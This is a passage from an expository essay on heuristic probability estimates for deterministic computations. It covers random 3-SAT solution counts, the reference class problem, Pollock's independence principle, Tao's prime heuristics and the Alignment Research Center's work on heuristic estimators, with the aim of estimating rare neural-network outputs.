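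3-XORSAT, a simpler relative of 3-SAT, shows the mechanism exactly. Each clause is an equation that requires the XOR of three bits to equal a given bit. Suppose a formula has two equations on the same three variables, and a fair coin determines each right-hand side. If the right-hand sides agree, the second equation adds nothing and half of all assignments satisfy both. If they disagree, no assignment does. The average share of satisfying assignments is 1/4, as it would be for unrelated equations, but each formula's share is either 1/2 or 0. Compared with an unrelated equation, each redundant equation in a larger formula halves the chance that the formula has any solution and doubles the number of solutions if there are some, so the average stays the same. According to *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010), large random 3-XORSAT formulas with between 0.918 and 1 equations per variable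 are almost surely unsatisfiable, but rare satisfiable ones with many solutions keep the average number of solutions exponentially large.

For 3-SAT, we can measure the spread by taking two assignments that agree on z of the n variables. A random clause fails on each of them with probability 1/8, and it fails on both with probability of about (z/n)³/8, because its three variables must all be ones on which the assignments agree. Both assignments therefore satisfy the clause with probability

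3/4 + (z/n)³/8.

Raising this to the power C and summing over all pairs of assignments gives the mean of the squared count. *Random k-SAT* explains that if pairs that agree on half the variables don't dominate this sum, the mean square is exponentially larger than the square of the mean. With 200 variables and 900 clauses, pairs that agree on roughly 155 variables dominate, and the standard deviation of the count is several thousand times the mean. Satisfying assignments occur in large groups that agree on most variables, and a few formulas have most of the satisfying assignments.

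### When the class average fits a single member

Castellani and Cavagna call a quantity self-averaging if its variance across samples goes to zero as the system grows. In nearly every large sample, its value is then close to its average. They mention quantities with two-peaked distributions as examples that are not self-averaging. The number of solutions near the threshold has such a distribution.

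Whether a quantity passes can depend on whether we take its logarithm. The sum Z usually fails because it fluctuates exponentially, while log Z divided by the system's size tends to pass, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes. Similarly, *On the concentration of the number of solutions of random satisfiability formulas* (2010) shows that, well below the threshold, the logarithm of the number of solutions divided by the number of variables settles to a limit. The counts themselves can still differ substantially. If two formulas each have around 10³⁷ solutions and the logarithms of their counts differ by 1%, one has more than twice as many solutions as the other. For counts that vary exponentially, *The high-d landscapes paradigm* (2022) gives the general rule that the mean is much larger than the typical value.

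Rare outputs matter most for safety, and small differences between networks greatly change how often they occur. Suppose two networks from the same class have normally distributed outputs with mean 0, the first with standard deviation 1 and the second with 0.6. Both give a positive output on half of all inputs, but the first gives an output above 3 with frequency 1.3 × 10⁻³ and the second with frequency 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The ratio is more than 4,000, so the first network accounts for almost all of their average frequency. Wu and colleagues saw variation on this scale when they measured how often random networks of the same size gave an output above 3. They needed seven ranges, each a factor of ten wide, to sort the results from 205 random seeds.

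An average over the class still limits what fraction of its networks can have a high frequency. Frequencies can't be negative, so if their average is 10⁻¹², at most one network in a thousand can have a frequency of 10⁻⁹ or more. This is Markov's inequality, which also explains why counting solutions gives a valid, if loose, upper limit on the 3-SAT threshold. The average gives no lower bound for a particular network, and it doesn't rule out that the network is one of the few with a high frequency.

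The spread of shares across the class is also the standard for judging an estimator. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the task is to estimate a given random formula's share of satisfying assignments, with a small squared error on average over formulas. Answering (7/8)ᶜ every time, without reading the formula, has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the share across the class. In a class like the one with five variables, it is hard to do much better. Where the shares vary widely, an estimator has to use the particular formula to do better, and even then a small average error is guaranteed only for formulas drawn in the same way.

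A formula chosen some other way can be arbitrarily far from the average. For example, a formula with 200 variables and 900 clauses that never uses "not" has a solution, because setting every variable to true satisfies every clause. The average over random signs is still (7/8)⁹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵³. For formulas with more of one sign than the other, the Alignment Research Center suggests treating the clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables. A clause without "not" fails only if all three of its variables are false, which is unlikely when most variables are true. Averaging over the possible numbers of true variables raises the estimate to between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻¹⁷.

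The corrected figure is itself an exact average over formulas that have no "not" and draw the variables in each clause at random. Noticing that this formula has no "not" replaces a class in which it would be very unusual with one in which it may be typical. The Center expects anyone who treats a trained network as a random one to make the same kind of mistake as the uncorrected figure, and says the resulting estimate of catastrophic behaviour would be terrible.

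## What a probability about one deterministic computation can mean

The averages in the last section were over formulas or weights produced by a known random procedure, but most networks that people worry about come with no such procedure. Suppose a network has 10,000 equally likely inputs and two activations, A and B, each of which is 1 on 1,000 of them. Nobody has counted the overlap, the number of inputs on which both are 1. Someone studies the network, finds no connection between A and B, and says that they are probably independent, so the overlap should be about 100. But the weights already fix the overlap at one number between 0 and 1,000, and that number isn't drawn at random. It isn't obvious what "probably" refers to here. At least four answers are in use, and they support different conclusions.

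### A frequency among similar computations

Perhaps A and B belong to a large class of activation pairs, and in most of those pairs the overlap is close to the product. "Probably" then describes a frequency again, but over computations instead of inputs. Anyone can check this frequency by taking 5,000 pairs from networks of the same kind, counting every overlap, and reporting how many are within 20% of the product. Insurers similarly use the accident rate of the narrowest group of drivers for which they have figures, a rule that Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, traces to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Such a group, whether of drivers or activation pairs, is called a reference class.

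The trouble is that one computation belongs to many classes. Testing whether a number is prime is a deterministic computation too, and there the classes are easy to count. The number 10,403 belongs to all four of these:

| Numbers from 10,001 to 11,000 | Share that are prime |
|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 10.6% |
| the 500 odd ones | 21.2% |
| the 268 not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 39.6% |
| the 110 not divisible by any prime below 100 | 96.4% |

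10,403 is not prime, because it equals 101 × 103. Each step down the table uses more true information, but the last step gives the worst answer. A still narrower class contains only 10,403. Its share of primes is 0, but finding that share requires working out whether 10,403 is prime.

The pair A and B belongs to several candidate classes, including pairs in the same layer, pairs that share an earlier activation, and pairs in networks trained on the same data. The fraction of nearly independent pairs will differ among these classes. If a known random procedure had produced the network, it would determine which class to use, but without one, somebody has to choose.

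Interpreting probability as something other than frequency doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the other main interpretations either face their own version of the problem or avoid it by being too uninformative to guide decisions. Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional, so "the probability that 10,403 is prime" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that it is odd". This clarifies what each probability means but doesn't settle which one to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) raises the same objection to treating probabilities as degrees of belief, because it remains open which objective facts should constrain the belief.

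*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. So a person who multiplies frequencies for thousands of activation pairs can find out how accurate the products are overall. That doesn't solve the problem for someone concerned with a single triple of conditions that would be catastrophic if they occurred together, who is in the same position as someone asking about 10,403.

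### Pollock's argument from counting

Pollock tried to justify the presumption of independence. He begins with general probabilities, such as the probability that a car of a certain make has a defective lock, which he defines as proportions among physically possible cases instead of actual ones. He calls them nomic probabilities, from the Greek word for law. If someone flips a fair coin once and then destroys it, its general probability of landing heads is still 1/2, although its actual frequency of heads is 0 or 1. Direct inference is the step from a general probability to a single case. For example, if we know that a particular car is of that make, we infer that its lock is defective with the same probability, unless we know something more specific about the car.

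The step is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable by default but further information, called a defeater, can cancel it. Pollock distinguishes defeaters that give a reason to reject the conclusion from those that only undermine the inference to it. Counting the inputs and finding an overlap of 325 would be a defeater of the first kind. Learning that A and B both respond to the same word in a prompt would be a defeater of the second kind, because the overlap could still be 100 but we would no longer have a reason to expect it.

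Pollock's principle of statistical independence is that if A has probability r and B has probability s, we may defeasibly expect both to hold with probability r × s. Pollock remarks that people who work with probabilities assume this constantly, and often apologetically. Pollock (2011), the journal version, keeps the claim that the assumption needs no apology, which is supported by an argument about counting sets.

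Two sets of 1,000 inputs chosen at random from the 10,000 share 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 100 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. Only a minute share of pairs have an overlap near 0 or near 1,000. Pollock proves that, for any chosen margin, the share of pairs whose joint frequency is within that margin of r × s approaches 1 as the total number of inputs grows and the two sets' frequencies, r and s, stay fixed. From this he infers, defeasibly, that the particular pair in question also has a joint frequency close to r × s.

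Fixed frequencies matter to the theorem. With 10,000 inputs and smaller sets, the product quickly stops describing the typical pair:

| Size of each set | Average overlap | Standard deviation | Chance of no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.0 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 99% |

In the last row, the product of the two frequencies is one in a million, which is the average joint frequency over placements of the sets. No single placement has that joint frequency, because the smallest possible value above zero is one in 10,000. The overlap is almost always empty, and when it isn't, the joint frequency is at least a hundred times the product.

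Real networks have far more inputs, which removes this difficulty. Among 10⁴⁷ equally likely prompts, two randomly placed conditions, each with frequency 10⁻⁶, share about 10³⁵ prompts, and the standard deviation is a negligible fraction of that number. The counting argument then gives practical certainty if the two conditions are placed like random sets.

### Whether activations are randomly placed

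Pollock has heard the objection that the proofs tacitly assume a uniform distribution over sets, and replies that they only count proportions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but moving from nearly all pairs to this pair also requires treating A and B as typical. For that step, Pollock requires the properties to be "projectible", which roughly means that they support generalisation from cases. He concedes that nobody has a good analysis of projectibility and assumes without argument that the properties in question qualify.

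We have a specific reason to doubt Pollock's rule for activations. A set of 10⁴⁷ prompts has 2 to the power 10⁴⁷ subsets. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has only 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ possible settings, so nearly every subset is one that no activation of such a network could pick out. (The essay *steelmanning heuristic arguments* uses the same kind of count to show that most functions have no circuit of reasonable size.) Exceptions to Pollock's rule are a vanishing share of all pairs of subsets, but they still vastly outnumber the networks, so his theorem would remain true even if every pair of activations in every buildable network were an exception.

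We can't tell from the theorem alone whether they are exceptions, so the case for independence has to come from what people know about networks. Pollock makes a related concession about another of his principles, which says that an unknown probability is 1/2 by default. He expects it to fail in most cases of interest, because we usually ask how two properties are related when we already suspect a connection. Safety researchers pick out activations because they bear on the same harmful output, which is a reason to suspect that those activations are connected.

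Pollock's theory has a defeater for this situation. Two sensors that detect the same event are not independent. If one fires, the event is more likely, and so is a signal from the other. But if we know whether the event is happening, a signal from one sensor gives no further information about the other. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs contain a threat, and that A and B are each 1 on 550 of these and on 450 of the remaining 9,000, with no other connection between them. The expected overlap is then 1,000 × 0.55² + 9,000 × 0.05² = 325 inputs, more than three times the 100 expected if A and B were independent across all inputs. Activations in a neural network often respond to a common feature of the input. By Pollock's rules, someone who knows of such a feature should therefore presume independence only among inputs that are alike in that respect.

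Another defeater applies when A and B can be 1 only inside some smaller set of inputs with frequency g. Pollock then replaces r × s with r × s / g. In the three-input circuit from earlier, the two AND gates have frequency 3/8 each and can be 1 only when X is 1, which holds for half the inputs. The formula gives a joint frequency of 3/8 × 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 18/64. The true value is 16/64, and the plain product is 9/64.

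The inputs on which A or B is 1 always form such a smaller set, unless they are all the inputs. If the existence of such a set were enough to defeat the presumption, nobody could ever presume independence. Pollock answers that the presumption is defeated only if a person knows of a specific set and has picked it out by something other than A and B themselves. For example, anyone who knows that four-legged creatures and creatures with hair are all animals should not presume that the two properties are independent among living things in general. A person's knowledge therefore affects whether the presumption stands, but not the proportions behind it.

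Pollock's definition of a single-case probability fits deterministic computations badly. He defines a claim's probability as the proportion of worlds in which it is true, among all physically possible worlds that agree with everything a person knows. If the person knows the weights and the list of inputs, the overlap is the same number in all of these worlds. The claim "the overlap is between 80 and 120" is then true in all of them or in none, so its single-case probability is 1 or 0, however little the person has calculated.

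### A gambler who can't finish the calculation

Ordinary probability theory has the same consequence for degrees of belief. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The weights and inputs together imply the exact overlap, so anyone certain of the weights and inputs must also be certain of the overlap. Every mathematical theorem gets probability 1, and every mathematical falsehood gets 0. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

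Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, proposed loosening the theory of personal probability. Roughly, a statement stays possible for a person until that person knows it to be false, and a person can know some premises without knowing everything that follows from them. I. J. Good called a probability "dynamic" if it changes through thinking, without any new observation. In chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position determine whether a move wins, but a player's probability that it wins still changes as the player examines more lines.

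On this reading, "A and B are probably independent" describes the opinion of someone with limited time. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026) calls this a subjective probability, the best guess of a "smart but still computationally bounded gambler". Such a gambler might put 50% on the trillionth digit of π being even and 52% on a party winning the next election, and see no correlation between the two. The main advantage of this reading is that it applies directly to one fixed computation, without requiring a class of similar computations or a random placement of sets.

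Winer's example from number theory shows how much a subjective lack of correlation can change an estimate. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone wants to estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and calculates 1,000 of the values, finding 520 that are +1 and 480 that are −1. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A gambler who expects each value to be 0 on average, and sees no correlation between values, learns nothing from these 1,000 about the rest, so the gambler's estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

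If the values behave like a billion independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero. The gambler's estimate is then around a thousand times more accurate than sampling, whose typical error is 0.03. But if λ leaned towards +1 by 0.04, the gambler would keep missing it until a sizeable share of the billion values had come in. Winer accepts that such an estimator could do terribly. ARC holds that if the assumption is false, there must be an argument that explains why, and someone could supply this argument to the estimator as advice.

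A proof can make part of that gamble unnecessary. According to ARC's post, the lack of correlation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N values of λ grows more slowly than N to any power above 1/2, which is about how a sum of N coin flips grows. (A separate conjecture, due to Chowla, concerns whether neighbouring values are correlated.) A proof of this bound would not change the values of λ, but someone who had it would no longer have to guess how fast the sum can grow.

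Without the rule that every theorem gets probability 1, some other condition has to constrain the probabilities, or any set of opinions would do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a precise one, treating probabilities as market prices for bets on mathematical statements. The prices meet the condition if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the condition. If no efficient strategy can predict the digits of π, the algorithm's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 1/10 for later and later digits. But the guarantee covers only the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use, so the result can't be used to judge how far to trust today's price for one statement about one network.

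Christiano and colleagues start instead with rules that a practical estimator should obey. One rule is that once someone presents a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate must be at least 0. Proofs that nobody has presented don't constrain the estimate, so this rule replaces the demand that people know all of mathematics. Other rules are that the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates, as with averages, and that repeating an argument or adding an irrelevant one must not change the estimate. These rules are hard to satisfy together. Consider an estimator that always guesses the midpoint of the proven range, and two complicated quantities A and B that are each 0 or 1. If nobody can prove anything else about them, the estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the four estimates should add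 up to 1, but they add up to 2. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.

A gambler's probabilities are still opinions, even if they are consistent. Winer notes that reasonable people can disagree about the subjective correlation between two open problems in computer science. Two people with different amounts of computing time can disagree about A and B without either having made a mistake, which is a problem if a regulator wants one number.

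Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging less whether it is true than whether there is likely to be a reason for it. He connects the two with a "no-miracle" principle: a surprising statement won't be true unless it is true for a reason. An overlap of 325 between A and B would be surprising, so "probably independent" would mean that there is probably no reason for such an overlap. The two people may therefore be disagreeing about whether there is a reason, and they can look for one. However, Gowers restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements, and a condition on the 4,000th activation of layer 37 is not obviously natural.

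### A rule for calculating, with no probability behind it

One can also multiply the frequencies without saying what the result is a probability of, as number theorists routinely do. Tao (2012), in *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*, describes this as "pretending" that fixed facts, such as whether a given number is prime, are random events. Tao's basic heuristic is to presume independence when there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. The advanced heuristic, which we applied to the three-input circuit earlier, is to presume independence only given whatever causes an obvious correlation. Tao calls the procedure vague and non-rigorous, and admits that what counts as an "obvious reason" is subjective. The argument for using it is that it tends to give good answers.

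Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are the standard example. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, each x up to N has a probability of roughly 1/ln²N of starting a twin pair, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs. For N = 10⁸, this is roughly 295,000. Smaller numbers are more often prime, so summing 1/ln²x over the numbers up to N gives a higher estimate of about 333,500.

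There are actually 440,312 pairs. The two events are related, and the relation is easy to find. If x is prime, it is almost certainly odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it for only one of the three possible remainders of x, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The corresponding factors are 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The product of the factors for all primes is about 1.32, and the corrected estimate is 440,368, which is 56 too high.

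Christiano and colleagues use this example to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, chance and defeasibility. Chance is the variation to expect if the independence assumption is right. The plain rule predicts about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be very surprising, and there are four. Up to 10⁸, the chance variation is roughly the square root of the predicted count, or about 580 pairs in either direction. Defeasibility is the possibility that the assumption is wrong because of a relation that nobody has noticed yet. The uncorrected estimate was off by nearly 107,000 pairs, about 185 times the variation expected from chance.

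The rule does much worse with primes that differ by 1. The separate frequencies are practically the same as before, so multiplying them predicts about 333,500 pairs (x, x + 1) up to 10⁸. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. If we also treat different pairs as independent of each other, the rule gives probability 1 to the false statement that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same calculation gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, the statement that there are infinitely many twin primes. Most mathematicians believe this conjecture, but it was still unproved when Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022.

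So the probability of 1 makes no allowance for overlooked structure. Christiano and colleagues say this and do not require their estimates to be calibrated. (Estimates are calibrated if, for example, statements given a 90% probability turn out true about 90% of the time.) For the activations A and B, someone may report an overlap of "100, give or take 9". The 9 covers only chance variation. It does not cover the possibility that A and B both respond to threats and overlap on 325 inputs, and no calculation from the two frequencies alone can account for that possibility.

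### How far a good record reaches

This rule is judged by its results, and those in number theory are impressive. Schneider (2026) quotes Tao's remark that random models let researchers confidently predict the answers to a large proportion of the open problems in analytic number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal way to exclude spurious ones.

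The heuristic's known failures involve structure that took substantial mathematics to find. Tao applies the basic heuristic to xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ by treating each number a as an nth power with probability of about a^(1/n − 1). The expected number of solutions with zⁿ between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ is then at most of order 2^((3/n − 1)k). This grows with k for n = 2 and shrinks for n above 3, which correctly suggests infinitely many solutions in the first case and finitely many in the second. For n = 3 it stays constant, so the total should grow slowly without bound, but there are no solutions in positive whole numbers. Cubic equations of this kind have an algebraic structure that can generate new solutions from old ones in some cases and exclude solutions in others. Some cubics have most of the solutions that the heuristic predicts for a typical cubic, and others have only finitely many.

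*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* questions whether a track record in number theory should count as evidence elsewhere. Its author originally thought the success of simple random models in both mathematics and statistics was no more significant than the fact that π is often a good guess on a trigonometry exam, and no basis for a general theory. The author later took back part of this, persuaded by the idea that a circuit's surprising behaviour must have a reason. The doubt about the track record still stands, because applying it to a neural network requires assuming that activations are relevantly like primes, which is a choice of reference class.

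Even for primes, the rule doesn't settle which events to treat as independent. In the random model that Harald Cramér published in 1936, each number n is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the other numbers. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, recounts that the model is useful but imperfect, as Cramér himself had already shown. Suitably modified, it seems to fit twin primes better than it fits primes. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models*, construct a different model. For every prime up to some limit, they choose one remainder at random and remove all numbers that leave that remainder when divided by the prime. They keep the numbers that remain after all the removals.

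Both models match the ordinary density of the primes, but they may disagree about the largest gap between neighbouring primes up to x. Cramér's model puts it at about ln²x, and a refinement by Andrew Granville puts it at least 12% higher. In *Prime number models, large gaps, prime k-tuples and the square-root sieve*, Ford (2019) says that the new model may contradict both, depending on how tight a certain estimate is, and considers it the better predictor for large gaps. The models all describe the same sequence of primes, and they disagree about its largest gaps, which are so rare that they provide the least data for deciding between the models.

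## Estimates that no set of inputs could produce

Cramér's random model gives 1,000,000 a probability of 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 7%, of being prime, even though it is even and so cannot be prime. This error matters little when number theorists only want to predict how many primes there are. A probability model of a network's activations can make the same kind of error by assigning positive probability to combinations of activations that no input produces. The error matters more here because parts of the network can compare activations with each other.

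In the three-input circuit from earlier, gate A is 1 only when gate X is 1, so no input gives A = 1 and X = 0. Treating the two gates as independent gives this combination a probability of 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16. An added gate that returns 1 exactly when A = 1 and X = 0 would never fire, but the independence assumption implies that it fires on 3/16 of inputs. If a catastrophe detector responded to that gate, the estimated risk would be 3/16 and the true risk 0.

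The Alignment Research Center credits Eric Neyman with the example that makes this a dilemma for anyone who models all the activations together. If the model allows combinations of activations that no input produces, it wrongly predicts that the network's consistency checks will sometimes fail, and its estimates can become unrelated to what the network does. If it allows only combinations that some input produces, it amounts to a distribution over inputs, and its estimate is exact for that distribution, which need not be D. For example, the gate-by-gate estimate of 30/64 for the circuit would be exact if the inputs 001 and 100 each had probability 15/64 instead of the 8/64 they have under D.

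Neyman's example shows that requiring an estimate to be exact for some set of inputs rules out good estimates, even though the requirement seems modest.

### Half of one input

Suppose a random procedure produces a function f on N inputs. Half the time f is 0 everywhere, and half the time it is 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. No fast method can distinguish the two cases. The Center thinks that a suitable distribution over 3-SAT formulas probably behaves like this. Let N be 2²⁰, about a million, and let D be uniform. A computer could try a million inputs, so the difficulty arises only for much larger N, but the ratios are the same.

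The output frequency of f is either 0 or 1/N, which is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Its expected value is 1/(2N), or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

| Estimate | Error if f is 0 everywhere | Error if f is 1 at one input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/N | 1/(2N²) |
| 1/(2N) | 1/(2N) | 1/(2N) | 1/(4N²) |

Guessing 1/(2N) instead of 0 halves the mean squared error, although the guess is never right. The mean absolute error is 1/(2N) for both guesses, so this gain depends on squaring the errors. But guessing 1/(2N) also gives a more accurate total. Over a thousand such functions, the estimates sum to 500/N, which is close to the sum of the true frequencies, while guesses of 0 sum to 0.

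A model that allows only possible activations can't produce this estimate. If f is 0 everywhere, its frequency is 0 under every distribution over inputs. A positive estimate would therefore prove that f is 1 somewhere, which by assumption is usually too hard to prove. So the model's estimate has to be 0 for nearly every function.

To get 1/(2N), we have to give each input a 1/(2N) chance of being the one where f is 1. At least N − 1 of these possibilities are false, and if f is 0 everywhere, they all are. We can show that a particular one is false by running f on that input, but we gave it a probability of only 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. This fits the Center's conclusion that an estimator must be able to represent logical impossibilities while giving almost no probability to any particular one.

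A good expectation of a frequency therefore need not be a possible frequency. The same thing happens when Christiano and colleagues consider the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. For a = 6 and b no larger than a, they look at the 1,296 whole numbers above 6⁴ and up to twice 6⁴. Six of these have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 7⁴, is a fourth power. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimated share of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ for numbers that are both, but the smallest possible share above zero is 1/1,296, which is 216 times larger. The estimate makes sense only as a chance of about 0.5% that the share is 1/1,296. The actual share is 0, because 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power.

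### Negative frequencies

The Center tentatively proposes describing activations only by summary quantities, not by a full distribution. Examples are moments (means, covariances and averages of products of three or more activations). No distribution has to match all of these quantities, as long as nobody knows of a specific contradiction among them. This makes estimates like 1/(2N) possible, but it also allows plainly absurd ones.

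Suppose three activations U, V and W are each +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. U and V differ on 5% of inputs, and so do V and W. Nobody has compared U with W, so we presume that they are independent and differ on 50%. How often does V differ from both? U and W differ exactly when V differs from one of them but not the other. So

50% = 5% + 5% − 2 × (the share on which V differs from both),

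and that share comes out at −20%.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, rewritten so that the variables U, V and W take the values ±1, each variable has a variance of 1. The covariance is 0.9 for U and V and for V and W. The covariance of U and W is unknown, and their method sets it to 0. The estimated average of (U − 2V + W)² is then −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative.

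A negative frequency is obviously an error. The same assumptions also imply that all three activations agree on 70% of inputs, which is impossible but harder to notice. V differs from U on only 5% of inputs and from W on only 5%, so all three must agree on at least 90%.

Raising the −20% to 0 still leaves estimates that no set of inputs could produce. V can differ from both of the others, from exactly one, or from neither, and the estimates for these cases are −20%, 50% and 70%. They add up to 100% before the correction and 120% after it. Christiano and colleagues also object that such truncation discards the information behind the estimate and puts the answer at the edge of what is possible.

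A better default here is to presume that U and W are independent given V. V then differs from both on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, U and W differ on 9.5%, and no frequency is negative. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right guess, but they don't know how to extend it to higher moments without an exponential slowdown. For example, when a quantity has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth moment of 103, their default assumption gives a sixth moment of 1,515, but every distribution with that variance and fourth moment has a sixth moment of at least 103², or 10,609.

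The problem also arises in the Alignment Research Center's work on 3-SAT, where the aim is to estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a formula. Many of the formula's variables may appear mostly with one sign, and it is easy to correct the estimate for any one of them. Combining these corrections by linear regression gives a lower mean squared error over random formulas than a single correction for the overall balance of signs, but it can produce estimates below 0 or above 1. One could clamp the result or use another kind of regression, and the Center says the choice depends on what the estimate is for.

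### Rules that pull against each other

Most of the trouble so far comes from three of the rules that Christiano and colleagues set for a reasonable estimator: the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates (linearity), no estimate may fall below a proven minimum (respect for proofs), and irrelevant arguments must not change an estimate.

The moment method above meets all their conditions except respect for proofs. Truncating negative values restores respect for proofs but breaks linearity. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm from Neyman's doctoral thesis that, for circuits, satisfies both conditions. The algorithm lists the constraints and solves them with linear programming, but uninformative arguments change its estimates.

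None of the conditions requires that a valid argument improve the estimate. In the earlier example of a sum A + B + C, where each number is +1 or −1, a proof that A = 1 makes the estimate worse if B and C are both −1. If we treat B and C as coin tosses, this happens a quarter of the time, and the proof still lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2. But B and C are fixed numbers, so it isn't clear what this mean is taken over.

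### Errors that the estimator could not have predicted

The 2024 paper tries a different requirement, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If you already expect to raise your estimate tomorrow, you should raise it today. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. The paper's main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5 and the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs it is 78, which is exact. (If the digits were random, a gap of 12 would be unremarkable, since their sum would have a standard deviation of about 13.)

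Iterated estimation is the condition that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π′ is part of Π.

After the first proof, the best estimate of the next estimate is 90.5, although the next estimate will turn out to be 90.

Neyman's function behaves the same way. Suppose someone runs f on half of its N inputs. They have a 1/4 chance of finding the input where f is 1, which doubles the estimate from 1/(2N) to 1/N. Otherwise the estimate drops to 1/(3N), because the chance that f is 1 anywhere has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. The average of the new estimates is 1/4 × 1/N + 3/4 × 1/(3N) = 1/(2N), the same as the old estimate.

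A stronger condition, error orthogonality, also requires the estimator to expect no correlation between its error and anything else it has estimated from the same arguments. If its estimates tended to be too low when another quantity was high, adding a multiple of that quantity would improve them.

Both conditions are attractive but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation just by returning its present estimate whenever it is asked to estimate its own later one, and this would not improve its other estimates. The conditions also concern expressions that contain the estimator's own code, so they give little guidance on what it should estimate for simple quantities, such as the output frequency of a small circuit.

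### Accuracy over a collection of problems

To avoid these problems, Christiano and colleagues replace the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average. This requires a distribution over quantities to be estimated. Call it Q, to keep it apart from the input distribution D. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0, for Y drawn from Q.

With X = 1, the condition is that the errors average to zero. An estimator can easily meet it by answering 1/(2N) for every one of Neyman's functions, or (7/8)ᶜ for every random 3-SAT formula with C clauses. Other predictors require more. Suppose each quantity is 2a + 3b, with a and b drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an estimator answers 3b. Each error is 2a, the term the estimator leaves out. These errors average to zero, but the average of error times a is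 2.

Linear regression gives an estimator that is accurate with respect to any given list of predictors, so it is a natural way to merge several arguments into one estimate. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems, and it worked poorly on both.

The first was the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. This is a sum over all the ways of splitting the variables into pairs, where each way contributes the product of its pairs' covariances. There are 3 ways for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty. Some large groups of terms are easy to add up, and each such partial sum is an estimate. To merge two estimates by regression, one needs to know how many terms they share, and counting these is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula. One can estimate the number by sampling, but their method can need exponentially many samples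 if the two sums are almost the same. They conjecture that no fast method merges such estimates with perfect accuracy.

Christiano and colleagues also considered the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. Presuming independence in different ways gives three estimates, one from the row totals, one from the column totals and one from the total of all entries. Merging them by regression over matrices of independent normal entries puts a negative weight on the third. For a 3 × 3 matrix with one 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the merged estimate is about −0.0025, even though a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third is a sensible alternative that is never negative for such matrices, but its errors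 don't average to zero over any natural distribution that they know of.

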